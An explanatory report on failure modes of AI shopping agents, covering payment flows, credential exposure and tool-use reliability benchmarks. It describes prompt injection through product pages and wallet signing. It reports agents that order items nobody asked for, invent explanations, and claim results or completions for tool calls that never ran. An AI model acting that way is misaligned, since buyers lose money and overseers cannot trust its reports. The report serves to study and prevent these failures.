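# How agentic commerce systems fail: hallucinated actions, model drift and exposed payment credentials

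## How an AI agent pays for an order

Agentic commerce is buying and selling through AI systems that act for a person or a company. The system looks for a product, fills a cart and pays, and the buyer may never open the shop's website. Mastercard (2025) gives the example of a request to replace a pair of running shoes for under $120, with delivery by Friday. It also cites a forecast that the market will grow from $136 billion in 2025 to $1.7 trillion in 2030, though as a card network it has an incentive to quote a high figure.

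An order placed by an AI agent can go wrong in ways that rarely happen when a person checks out. The agent can buy something nobody asked for or report a purchase that never happened. Its behavior can change after an update, so an order that worked in March can fail in June. The software that connects it to shops and banks can also leak payment credentials or alter the order in transit. Where each fault occurs depends on who handles each step of the payment.

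### The parts of the system

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling software tools in a loop. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, a structured request that gives the tool's name and arguments. A product search, for example, might have the arguments "running shoes", size 10 and a maximum price of $120. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. Many tools belong to other companies, and the harness reaches them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or an action from another.

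A model's context is the text it can see when it chooses its next action. The context holds the buyer's request, the operator's instructions and the results of earlier tool calls in one stream, and the model cannot reliably tell commands from information. This makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads. For example, a dishonest seller could write in a product description that shopping assistants should add a second pair, and the model might comply as if the buyer had asked for it.

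A card number in the model's context can end up in any later tool call. If the harness stores the number and the context contains only a label such as "the Visa on file", the model cannot reveal the number, but it can still send the harness a request to charge the card.

### The shoe order, step by step

Suppose the buyer makes the request on a Monday, and means $120 as a ceiling on everything, tax and shipping included. (The request does not settle this. An agent that took $120 as the shelf price would not be obviously wrong.)

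OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* lists each data field the parties exchange in an order like this one. It is part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard for purchases by agents. OpenAI wrote the spec for a Buy button in ChatGPT that it has since dropped, but the spec is still a useful example of how the parties divide the work. The parties are the buyer, the merchant, OpenAI (which operates the agent), and a payment provider, a company such as Stripe or Adyen that processes card payments for merchants.

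The buyer sends the agent a request in plain text, perhaps with a shoe size and an address from an earlier conversation. The request contains no payment credential, which here means anything that lets its holder move money. The operator may already have the buyer's card on file, but the model doesn't need to see it at this stage.

The agent then searches for a product. Merchants send ChatGPT a product feed with descriptions, prices and stock, and can refresh it as often as every 15 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Key concepts*. That may not be often enough for products with many variants. In *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, Roshan Sadanani of Stripe gives the example of a sneaker in 14 color combinations, each with its own available sizes, and argues that an agent must check stock at the moment of the offer. No payment credential is present during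 the search, but the agent reads more text by strangers in this step than in any other, so a prompt injection is most likely here.

To open a cart, ChatGPT sends the merchant an item identifier, a quantity and, if it has one, a delivery address, but no price. The merchant's server returns the full state of the cart: the items, the tax, the shipping options with their earliest and latest delivery times, the total, and a status that shows whether the cart is ready for payment. The merchant therefore supplies the price and delivery date, while the model's main contribution is the choice of identifier. If the model picks the wrong identifier, the merchant returns a valid cart containing the wrong product.

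Say the shoes cost $99.00 and the tax comes to $7.92. In OpenAI's worked example the merchant preselects the cheapest shipping, which takes four to five days. For a Monday order that means Friday or Saturday, so the agent has to send an update that selects express delivery. If express costs $12.00, the merchant returns a new total:

9,900 (shoes) + 792 (tax) + 1,200 (shipping) = 11,892

The amounts are in cents because OpenAI requires totals in the currency's smallest unit. This is easy to get wrong, and one of OpenAI's sample responses shows the same tax as 30 in one field and "0.30" in another. No payment credential is involved yet, only an API key that identifies ChatGPT to the merchant.

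The next step is authorization, which here means the buyer's permission rather than the bank's approval of a charge, the usual meaning in the card business. The buyer reviews the $118.92 cart and presses Buy. OpenAI then sends the card details to a payment provider and requests a token, a stand-in for the card. The payment company Worldline documents the same sequence for its merchants and says the provider returns a single-use token to OpenAI. The full card number therefore goes from OpenAI to the payment provider without passing through the merchant.

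Stripe's version of the token is a limited payment token in the strict sense, a stand-in that works only within set limits. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes limits on the seller, the currency, the maximum amount and the time until expiry, with the maximum set to match the transaction. For the shoes, that is 11,892 cents payable to one merchant. (By "agent" Stripe means the business that runs the agent and whose Stripe account stores the card. The language model need not see the card or the token.)

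To pay, ChatGPT calls the merchant's "complete" function with the token, the buyer's name and email address, and usually a billing address. The merchant passes the token to its payment provider, which charges the card behind it. With a Stripe token, the merchant can see the card's brand and last four digits, and possibly Stripe's estimates of how likely it is that the card is stolen or that a bot is using it. The call can still fail if the shoes have sold out or if the bank declines the charge or requires an extra identity check.

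If the call succeeds, the merchant's reply gives the status "completed" and should identify the new order. This status covers only the checkout. The merchant later sends OpenAI signed messages when the order is created, in manual review, confirmed, canceled, shipped or fulfilled. An order can therefore fail after the agent has told the buyer that it went through. Sadanani raises the case of an agent confirming an order that the merchant's older back-office software then rejects after a fraud check, and asks how the buyer would find out. The confirmation needs no new payment credential. When the merchant uses Stripe's token, both the operator and the merchant receive a notice.

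A refund takes a different route from the purchase. OpenAI's specification gives ChatGPT five functions (create, retrieve, update, complete and cancel), but none of them returns money, and cancel works only until the checkout is complete. If the shoes do not fit, the agent can at best pass the complaint to the merchant, whose own systems send the refund request to the payment provider, typically using the merchant's secret API key. The merchant then reports the refund to OpenAI with an amount and a type, which is either store credit or a return to the original payment method. A buyer who wants the $118.92 back on the card needs to know the type, so the agent should report it along with the refund.

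### Paying through ChatGPT and Gemini in late 2026

Instant Checkout, the Buy button inside ChatGPT, did not last. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* that the first version had lacked flexibility. It said merchants could use their own checkouts and that it would focus on helping people find products. By November 11, EconoTimes was describing the effort as over in *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026).

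Two days later, OpenAI returned to payments with a different approach. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that lets OpenAI's agents pay at merchants that keep their existing payment systems. Agents called dots can use it first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, describes how a purchase works. The buyer adds a card once. Before each purchase, the buyer reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. This approval also creates a record of what the buyer allowed. The card network issues a token only after the buyer approves. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card.

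For the shoe order, the wallet changes the authorization and payment steps, while most of the other steps stay the same. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the purchase is still charged to the real card and that the buyer keeps that card's protections for eligible disputes. The token also works with existing checkout flows, so a merchant can accept it without building the ACP functions. Merchants that want a checkout inside ChatGPT can still offer one by providing the ACP functions as tools that ChatGPT calls, as Checkout.com's *Accept a payment via ChatGPT* explains.

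At the start of December 2026, OpenAI's wallet was three weeks old and open only to adults in the United States with a ChatGPT Pro subscription and an eligible US card. Google's assistant Gemini had gained a task mode in November. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, for US users, this mode pays by card through Visa and Mastercard tokens, and Newsroom America adds that Google applies spending caps. In Canada, buyers could use Google Pay inside Gemini and Google's AI search to pay at lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, Simons and some merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify, according to *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026).

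Shopify had already opened the checkouts of all its eligible merchants to browser agents, which operate a website much as a person would, as PYMNTS reported in *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026). Constantin reports, however, that Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets. In late 2026, whether an agent could buy the shoes depended a good deal on which shop stocked them.

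### What a thief could do with each credential

Agentic commerce systems use four kinds of payment credential. They differ more in what a thief can gain from them than in how hard they are to steal.

| Credential | Who normally holds it | What a thief could do | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | The buyer, the agent's operator, the payment provider | Shop at many online merchants, sometimes only with the security code as well | The card's limit, the bank's fraud checks, the buyer's right to dispute a charge |
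| Limited payment token | The operator, then one merchant | Very little, unless the thief controls the named seller | Seller, amount and expiry; the operator can revoke it |
| Merchant's secret API key | The merchant's servers | Whatever the key permits, which may include charges, refunds and access to customer records | The key's permissions, and how soon the merchant replaces it |
| Wallet key | The agent's harness, a signing service, or the model itself | Send the wallet's contents elsewhere | The balance and any spending rules built into the wallet; a settled transfer is usually final |

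A stolen merchant secret key can put all of that merchant's customers at risk, rather than the one buyer exposed by a stolen card number. The operator's secret key needs the same care. In Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, the caller authenticates with a secret key to create a limited token, and chooses the seller and the usage limits. Someone who stole that key could try to issue new tokens on cards stored in the operator's account and choose their limits. The tight limit on the $118.92 token would not prevent this, because the thief would not need that token.

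Some payment tokens are more tightly limited than others. Stripe's shared token works for one seller. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* describes a second product, network tokens from Mastercard or Visa, which an agent can use at many sellers within the scope of what the customer intended. A network token is more convenient for a buyer whose agent shops around, but it is also worth more to a thief. How much more depends on how precisely someone has turned the customer's intent into limits that a computer can enforce.

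Wallet keys are used in cryptocurrency, where whoever holds the private key can sign transfers. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the language model either controls private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign. An attacker who uses a hidden instruction to make the model sign a transfer can do as much damage as one who steals the key, and there is no card issuer to reverse the transfer.

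### The payment protocols

Several competing open standards define how agents, merchants and payment providers communicate. They cover different parts of the process, so a single purchase can use more than one.

ACP covers the checkout between an agent and a merchant. Stripe and OpenAI launched it in September 2025, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now names Meta as a third creator and lists product feeds, delegated payment and order tracking among its parts. Since March 2026 OpenAI has used it chiefly to bring merchants' catalogs into ChatGPT. (Mao and colleagues use the same initials for an unrelated cryptocurrency protocol, the Agent Commerce Protocol.)

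Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) similarly lets an agent find a merchant's products, build a cart, pay and track the order without custom software for each merchant. In September 2026, Rijo reported in *Explaining UCP* that only 26 sites had adopted it. The Canadian launch two months later shows that Google's direct checkout is live, but is not by itself evidence that the checkout uses UCP.

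The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles permission through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a buyer authorized. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* pairs one mandate for the contents of the cart with another for the payment. AP2 works inside a commerce protocol such as UCP, where mandates are an optional extension that takes effect only if the merchant and the agent's platform both support it. Google started AP2 and then donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). According to the FIDO Alliance, the version released alongside the transfer added purchases with no human present.

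There is little evidence that AP2 handles real orders. As of July 28, 2026, Lumar, which rates websites on their readiness for agents, had found early pilots but no verified production use by third parties. Newsroom America tagged its November item on Gemini's task mode with the protocol's name, which suggests a connection but does not establish that Gemini's payments carry mandates.

The other two protocols serve agents that buy data or computing from other programs. x402, started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, uses a long-dormant web status code, 402 "Payment Required". A server answers a request with that code and a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, builds on the same code, adds a receipt, and allows running tabs for services billed by use. Mao and colleagues found both in live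 use in early 2026, x402 with early adopters and MPP on Tempo's main network, and judged MPP the most operationally mature of the protocols they compared. Neither is a natural fit for buying shoes, since payments of this type, as Sadanani notes, have no shipping, no loyalty points and no step at which a person confirms. An agent buying shoes might still use x402 to pay a fraction of a dollar for a delivery quote.

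### How much autonomy the order needs

Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy in financial tasks:

- Level 0, advisory: the agent recommends, and people take every action.
- Level 1, supervised: the agent can carry out types of transaction that a person has approved in advance, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions.
- Level 2, delegated: the agent carries out a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review them from time to time.
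- Level 3, fully autonomous: people set goals and constraints, and nobody oversees individual transactions.

The shoe order needs Level 1. The buyer has approved one type of purchase, with a price ceiling and a deadline, and doesn't need to be present while the agent works. If the only pair in the right size costs $126, which is above the ceiling, the agent should treat it as an exception and ask the buyer.

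ChatGPT Wallet in its first form is stricter than this, since the buyer must approve every purchase. It falls somewhere between the first two levels because the agent acts but never pays on a standing permission. Mao and colleagues would call it a co-pilot, since they define an autonomous agent as one that holds assets or payment instruments and completes transactions without asking each time. Their survey concentrates on Levels 2 and 3, and not all of its warnings about agents that run whole portfolios apply to an agent buying a pair of shoes. Prompt injection is still a risk, because the agent reads the same product pages whether or not the buyer approves each purchase, and the buyer's fingerprint can authorize a cart that has been tampered with.

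The extra approval may not be permanent. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects buyers eventually to hand purchases over to agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A limit of "one pair of running shoes, $120, this week" would keep the agent at Level 1. A limit of "clothing, up to $500 a month" would be closer to Level 2, and the buyer might then learn of a wrong order only from the card statement.

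## How these failures differ from ordinary software bugs

A shop's checkout page is a program with a fixed sequence of steps. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, uses it as an example of software that is easy to test, because the buyer either has an order or doesn't. When an agent does the shopping, the checkout is still there, but a language model decides what goes into it, which changes how failures look and how engineers find them.

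### Four differences from a conventional checkout

A conventional checkout gives the same output for the same input. The same item, address and shipping option produce the same total unless somebody has changed a price or a tax rate. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and usually picks among them at random, so an agent given the same request for running shoes twice can buy two different pairs. This variation matters only if some of the outcomes are wrong.

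A checkout also has an exact specification. If the shoes, tax and express delivery should come to 11,892 cents, any other total is a bug. Shopping only partly fits Badagi and colleagues' argument that an AI application has no single expected output to test against. Nobody can write down the one correct pair of shoes in advance, but the quantity, payee and delivery date have exact answers that a program can check in the finished order. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in much this way. Its benchmark, from a team at Microsoft and several universities, lets the agent take any route through a simulated company's systems and then compares the final database with the required one.

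When a checkout fails, it usually returns an error, such as a declined card, but an agent that puts the wrong shoes in the cart gets a valid cart back. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 80.9% of them, the agent had called a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally, and in 67.2% the last tool result contained no error either. But there was often an error earlier. The largest type of failure (79.9% on average) was runs in which a tool call failed or a lookup found nothing, and the agent did not recover. Some agents carried on as if the step had worked. The harness's logs may therefore contain evidence of a failure even when the agent's last message reports success.

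Engineers usually start fixing a bug by reproducing it, but an agent's failure may not recur when the same task is rerun. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, researchers ran GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 tasks with the same code. The pass rate was 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result in the second run, with about 24 changing from pass to fail and as many from fail to pass. An engineer who reran one of the tasks that failed the first time could have seen it pass and closed the bug report.

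Ordinary software can also fail silently or unpredictably. A conventional checkout with last year's tax rate charges the wrong amount on every order and reports no error. Distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network, are unpredictable. If two buyers try to buy the last item in stock at the same moment, the winner depends on which message arrives first, and any resulting error may never recur in testing. Badagi and colleagues compare the growth from single models to teams of agents with the earlier move from single programs to distributed systems. Engineers can reuse much of what they learned then, such as detailed logging and retries that cannot charge a card twice. But a wrong tax rate eventually shows up in the accounts because it affects every order alike, whereas an agent might misread one request in a hundred, in a different way each time, and leave no such pattern.

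### Faults in the model and faults in the software around it

A model-dependent fault is a failure whose probability depends on the model, such as picking a trail shoe for a buyer who wanted a road shoe. A model-independent fault is a flaw in the harness, the software around the model, that remains whichever model is used. For example, if the harness treats a tax of "0.30", as in OpenAI's inconsistent sample response, as a number of cents, it will get the total wrong with every model.

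An engineer can fix the tax fault by correcting the code and adding a test, and the fix will hold for as long as that code is in use. The wrong-shoe error can't be fixed this way because no line of code is at fault. The operator can rewrite the instructions or switch to another model, but this only changes how often the error occurs, so someone has to measure the failure rate over many runs before and after the change. The rate is unlikely to reach zero, so the order also needs a check outside the model, such as code that compares the cart with the request before payment. Badagi and colleagues' testing scheme similarly puts the deterministic software in its own layer, beneath the tests of model behavior.

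To find out which kind of fault occurred, an engineer can rerun the logged tool call without the model. If the call returns the wrong total, the fault is in the software. If the call specified the wrong item, the fault is probably in the model, though the harness may have given it outdated stock data that would mislead any model.

Ordinary bugs and model failures can also combine. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 older models in a harness with a parsing flaw. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the call. Largely for this reason, agents in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, reported results from tools that had not run. Because some models triggered the flaw far more often than others, switching to one that never did would have hidden it, perhaps until the next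 model update. Changing the parser to reject such outputs would remove this cause of false reports for every model.

### Small error rates over a twelve-step order

In the tests by Li and colleagues, the stronger models made roughly ten to twelve tool calls per task. Suppose the shoe order takes twelve steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all twelve are right is

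0.99^12 ≈ 0.886

or about 89%, so roughly one order in nine contains a mistake. For 99% of orders to be free of mistakes, each step would have to succeed about 99.92% of the time.

Independence means that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. This is unrealistic, because later steps use the results of earlier ones. If each of 12 steps goes wrong in 1% of orders, the share of flawed orders can be anywhere from 1%, when the mistakes all fall in the same orders, to 12%, when no order has more than one. Independence gives 11.4%, near the top of that range. Mistakes that tend to occur together therefore produce fewer flawed orders than independent ones would, but more mistakes in each.

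Gurram measured how one error leads to others. Seven models each attempted the same tasks twice, once normally and once with a single wrong but valid-looking argument in the first tool call, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong final results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The models were weak by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

The 89% figure is also a simplification because it counts every mistake as final. About a quarter of the runs with a planted error still ended correctly. An agent that rereads the cart, notices the wrong size and corrects it will do better.

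### Repeating the same order

The same calculation applies to whole orders. A task that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9^8, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), usually written tau-bench, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can discard failed attempts, but it is less useful to a shopper who has already paid for them.

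For one task with a success probability of p, pass^k is p^k, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out. Testers don't know p, so they run the task n times, count the c successes and estimate

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The result is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. With ten successes it would be 100%. A single run moves the estimate by 80 percentage points, so ten runs are far too few to measure eight successes in a row.

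The runs also have to be interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that they are when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If the first run buys the last pair in size 10, the second fails for a reason unrelated to the agent, so testers use a simulated shop and reset it before each run.

A benchmark's pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, is averaged over many tasks, so it depends on how the failures are spread among them. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 43%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its single-attempt score is still 90%, but its pass^8 is also 90%. Any other mix with the same average falls between these two figures. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61% of tau-bench's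 retail tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%.

### Retail results for 2026 models

Single-attempt scores have risen considerably since then. Sierra created tau-bench and maintains its successors, and its *𝜏-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely scored above 80% on the retail tasks by May 2026. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), a leaderboard of published scores, listed Claude Opus 4.6 first on August 20 with 91.9%. The leaderboard files this under the original tau-bench, but the score is probably from the second version, τ²-bench. If 91.9% is the average for one attempt, pass^8 could be anything from 51% to 92%.

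Li and colleagues provide better evidence on repetition because they ran every task 20 times. Of their 507 tasks, 98 are in retail and the rest cover travel, insurance and support for employees. The last two columns count tasks from all five areas.

| Model | Retail tasks, one attempt | All tasks, one attempt | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7% | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
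| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.2% | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeed at almost the same rate when given one attempt at each task, but they fail very differently. GPT-6 Astra tends to fail the same tasks every time, so a developer can find many of them with a few test runs and keep the agent away from them. Kimi-K3 can do nearly every task some of the time, so its failures are much harder to predict.

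## Hallucinated actions and false confirmations

A success rate measures how often an agent fails, but not what it does when it fails. Some failed runs are harmless because the agent gives up and reports that it couldn't find the product. Others contain a hallucinated action, which is a tool call, a tool argument or a claim of completion with no basis in the buyer's request or in what the tools returned. If the agent reports an order that the merchant never received, the buyer may not find out until the delivery doesn't arrive.

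A hallucinated action has no origin in the agent's context, whereas an investigator can trace some other wrong orders to something there. For example, an agent might compare ten real prices and overlook the cheapest, or it might obey the wrong person by following a hidden instruction on a product page to add a second pair.

In every tool call, the model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, the harness runs the call, and the model reads the result and eventually reports to the buyer. Each step can fail in a different way.

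| Step | Fault | Example from the shoe order | Does ordinary software notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the tool | A tool that does not exist | The agent calls "buy_now", which the merchant does not offer | Yes, the harness returns an error |
| Choose the tool | A real tool, but the wrong one | The buyer asks for suggestions and the agent completes a checkout | No |
| Fill in the arguments | An argument name that does not exist | The agent writes "shoe_size" where the merchant expects "size" | Usually |
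| Fill in the arguments | A value with no basis | Size 9 for a buyer who takes a 10 | No, because 9 is a valid size |
| Run the call | The call never runs, or runs with another value | The harness skips the checkout call | Only if something compares the log with the agent's report |
| Read the result | A value the tool did not return | "Arrives Friday", when the delivery field was blank | No |
| Report | An action that did not happen | "Your shoes are on the way", while the cart is still open | Only if something compares the report with the merchant's records |

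### Choosing the tool

The harness puts each tool's name and description into the model's context, and the model should use them to choose a tool. To test whether models do this, Qi, Tang and colleagues changed the tools while keeping the requests the same (*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

The researchers took about 1,000 requests from two public benchmarks and built six versions of each tool list. Every list had at most ten tools, including a correct one. In one example, a user wants to book a flight to Paris for five people, and the first version contains the original tool, "book_flight". The second version renames it "trip_reservation" but keeps the description, "Book a flight for a specific destination". The third keeps the name and rewords the description. The fourth renames the arguments, so that "passenger_count" becomes "pax_count",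 and the fifth changes the name, description and arguments. The sixth keeps the original tool and adds decoys such as "book_flight_insurance".

An appendix gives results for four recent models. These are the shares of requests for which each model called a wrong or nonexistent tool:

| Model | Original tools | Tool renamed | Description reworded | Decoys added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
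| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% |

Renaming the tool did more damage than changing its description or adding a set of decoys, even though the description still stated plainly what the tool was for.

Qi and colleagues trace this to a preference for certain tool names that models have before they see which tools are available. They removed the tool list and had six open-weight models each name a tool ten times per request. On average, a model's most common answer made up 61% to 78% of its answers, depending on the model. When the list contained the preferred name, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, chose wrongly about 5% of the time. When the same tool appeared under another name with a reworded description, the model failed on 18% of the requests where its preference was weakest and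 79% of those where it was strongest.

The rates for renamed tools probably overstate the risk to a real order. The new names deliberately share no words with the old ones, but a merchant is more likely to change "create_checkout" to "create_checkout_session" than to "open_basket". The models also had only one turn. In a real harness, a call to a tool that no longer exists produces an error, and the agent can check the tool list again. Qi and colleagues count these calls together with calls to the wrong existing tool, which would run without an error.

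The four models also answered without reasoning first. Reasoning would not necessarily have helped, since Gurram cites earlier work in which models with enhanced reasoning invented tools more often.

These results support using shared standards such as ACP. If every merchant's checkout has the same five functions, the agent has to handle fewer unfamiliar function names.

The more expensive error is a call to a real tool that nobody asked for. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) ("AI agents leak personal data and buy without permission") describes a user who wanted only to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one, and the system paid for it with her refund, skipping the usual confirmation step. The account is second-hand and does not name the agent. The missing confirmation suggests a fault in the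 surrounding software as well as in the model, since a working confirmation step would have stopped the order regardless of what the model chose.

### Why fixes for one set of tools backfire

A developer might respond to these error rates by training the model to choose better. Qi and colleagues tried five published methods on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B. Three retrain the model, and two adjust its internal signals while it runs. The researchers tuned all five on the original tool names, as the methods' inventors had done.

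Every method lowered the rate of wrong choices on those original tools, by 8.0 percentage points on average. On the other five versions, error rates rose by a total of 13.5 points, or about 2.7 points per version on average. A method called Gorilla produced the largest improvement, cutting Qwen's error rate on the original tools from 19.4% to 9.1%, but after a renaming it raised the rate from 47.5% to 53.7%. None of the five methods lowered the average error rate across all six versions.

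The methods had mostly strengthened the habit. When the researchers repeated their test without the tool list, the models named their favorite tools more consistently than before. The more a method strengthened the favorites, the more it raised the average error rate (a rank correlation of 0.96 over ten pairs of method and model). A correlation over ten pairs could mislead, but a separate experiment supports the link. One method adds a fixed signal to the model's internal state. When Qi and colleagues removed the part of that signal that pointed toward the favorite tools, the harm to the other versions disappeared and most of the benefit on the original tools remained.

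In 37% to 50% of cases, fixing the tool choice for one request also broke it for a related request that needed a different tool from the same list. For example, a shopping agent that learns to call the checkout function for "buy these" might start calling it for "what would these cost?" A developer who tested only the first request would see an improvement and miss the new error.

Qi and colleagues propose a method that detects when a model's habits conflict with the current tool list, then directs more of the model's attention to the list. It cut Llama's error rate for renamed tools from 50.4% to 8.6%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a shop that uses a closed model through an API can't install it. It also reduced wrong argument values by less than one percentage point on average in each of the six models tested.

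### Filling in the arguments

An agent can choose the right tool and still send it the wrong instructions. If a model picks a wrong tool in a share s of calls, and makes an argument error in a share u of the rest, the share of calls with either kind of error is

s + (1 − s) × u

For Llama 3.1 8B on the original tools, Qi and colleagues measured s at 22.7% and u at 12.4%, so about 32% of its calls were wrong in some way (0.227 + 0.773 × 0.124 ≈ 0.32). Renaming the arguments more than doubled u, to 26.8%. Only the combined error rate is available for the four recent models. This rate ranged from 28.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 39.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash when the tool's name, description and arguments all changed at once.

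An invented argument name is the lesser problem, because a strict interface rejects it. A wrong value of the right type gets through.

In November 2026 an investor named Matt Smith gave an agent a photo of his shopping list and received 72 eggs, because the agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes the exchange that followed, which Smith posted as a screenshot. When Smith asked why it had ordered the eggs, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. Smith replied that his list had no such line, and the agent conceded that it had added the eggs for no reason.

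The product was real and the quantity was valid, so the shop's software accepted the order. The agent's first explanation was also a hallucination. A model keeps no internal record of why it chose a value, so when someone asks, it generates a plausible reason. Engineers investigating an order like this should read the logged calls and ignore the agent's account of them.

The agent also wrote that Smith had checked out the cart himself. If so, human approval did not catch the eggs. An extra item is easy to miss in a cart full of groceries and harder to miss in one that should contain a single pair of shoes, though a buyer could still overlook a wrong size.

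### Running the call

The model takes no part in this step, but the harness can still change what the agent asked for or fail to run it. Gurram's experiment with planted errors tested the first case. After the model wrote its first tool call, the software replaced one value before the tool ran. It might move a date by 180 days or substitute another patient's number. The agent could discover the change only by comparing the result with the original request.

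The planted error raised the share of wrong final results by 22.0 percentage points overall, but that figure includes many runs in which the altered call never took effect, because the agent made no call or wrote one that the tool rejected. In 376 pairs of runs, the agent made at least one call after the alteration and none failed validation. There the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, an increase of 44.7 points. Of the 277 tasks in this group that agents had solved without the planted error, they got 186 wrong with it. (Gurram selected the group by what happened after the alteration, so the figure describes those runs and is not a clean estimate of cause and effect.)

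Agents seldom noticed. Across all the pairs, 286 tasks went from right to wrong, and in 157 of them the main fault was that the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. In the shoe order, if a fault in the harness changed size 10 to size 9, the merchant would return a cart that plainly showed size 9, and an agent like these would often pay for it.

The test covered weather, calendars and medical records, and did not include shopping. Its seven models were older ones, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to o3-mini.

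When Gurram had a panel of three language models grade the same runs, the panel estimated the effect of the planted errors at 2.5 points instead of 22.0. The models had only a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and no record of the correct answer. By a simple text-matching score, the planted errors even appeared to improve the results, because an answer about the wrong city still shared words with the reference text. An operator who asks a second model whether a confirmation "looks right" repeats the panel's mistake unless that model also sees the buyer's request and the call that actually ran.

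### Reporting results from calls that never ran

Gurram's harness also had the parsing flaw that let a model give its final answer before its tool call had run. The shares of runs in which an agent reported a tool's result without having called any tool were:

| Share of runs | Models |
|---|---|
| About 40% | Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B (42.5%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (38.5%) |
| 10% to 18% | GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash (18.0% each), Qwen2.5-14B (17.0%), GPT-4o-mini (14.5%), GPT-4.1-mini (11.0%), DeepSeek-V3 (10.5%) |
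| Under 10% | o3-mini (8.0%), Qwen2.5-3B (6.5%), GPT-4.1-nano (0.5%), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B (0%) |

These rates are lower bounds, because the automatic counting rule missed roughly a third of the cases that a language model flagged. Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini and GPT-4o had only 50 runs each, so GPT-4o's true rate could be several percent even though its measured rate was 0%.

The rates depend heavily on the harness. The nine proprietary models had 469 runs with no tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written a call and a final answer together. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. The table shows how often each model triggered one particular flaw and does not rank the models by honesty.

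The simulated tools do not seem to cause these failures. In a smaller trial, four OpenAI models attempted 80 tasks each, once with simulated tools and once with real ones such as web search. They gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

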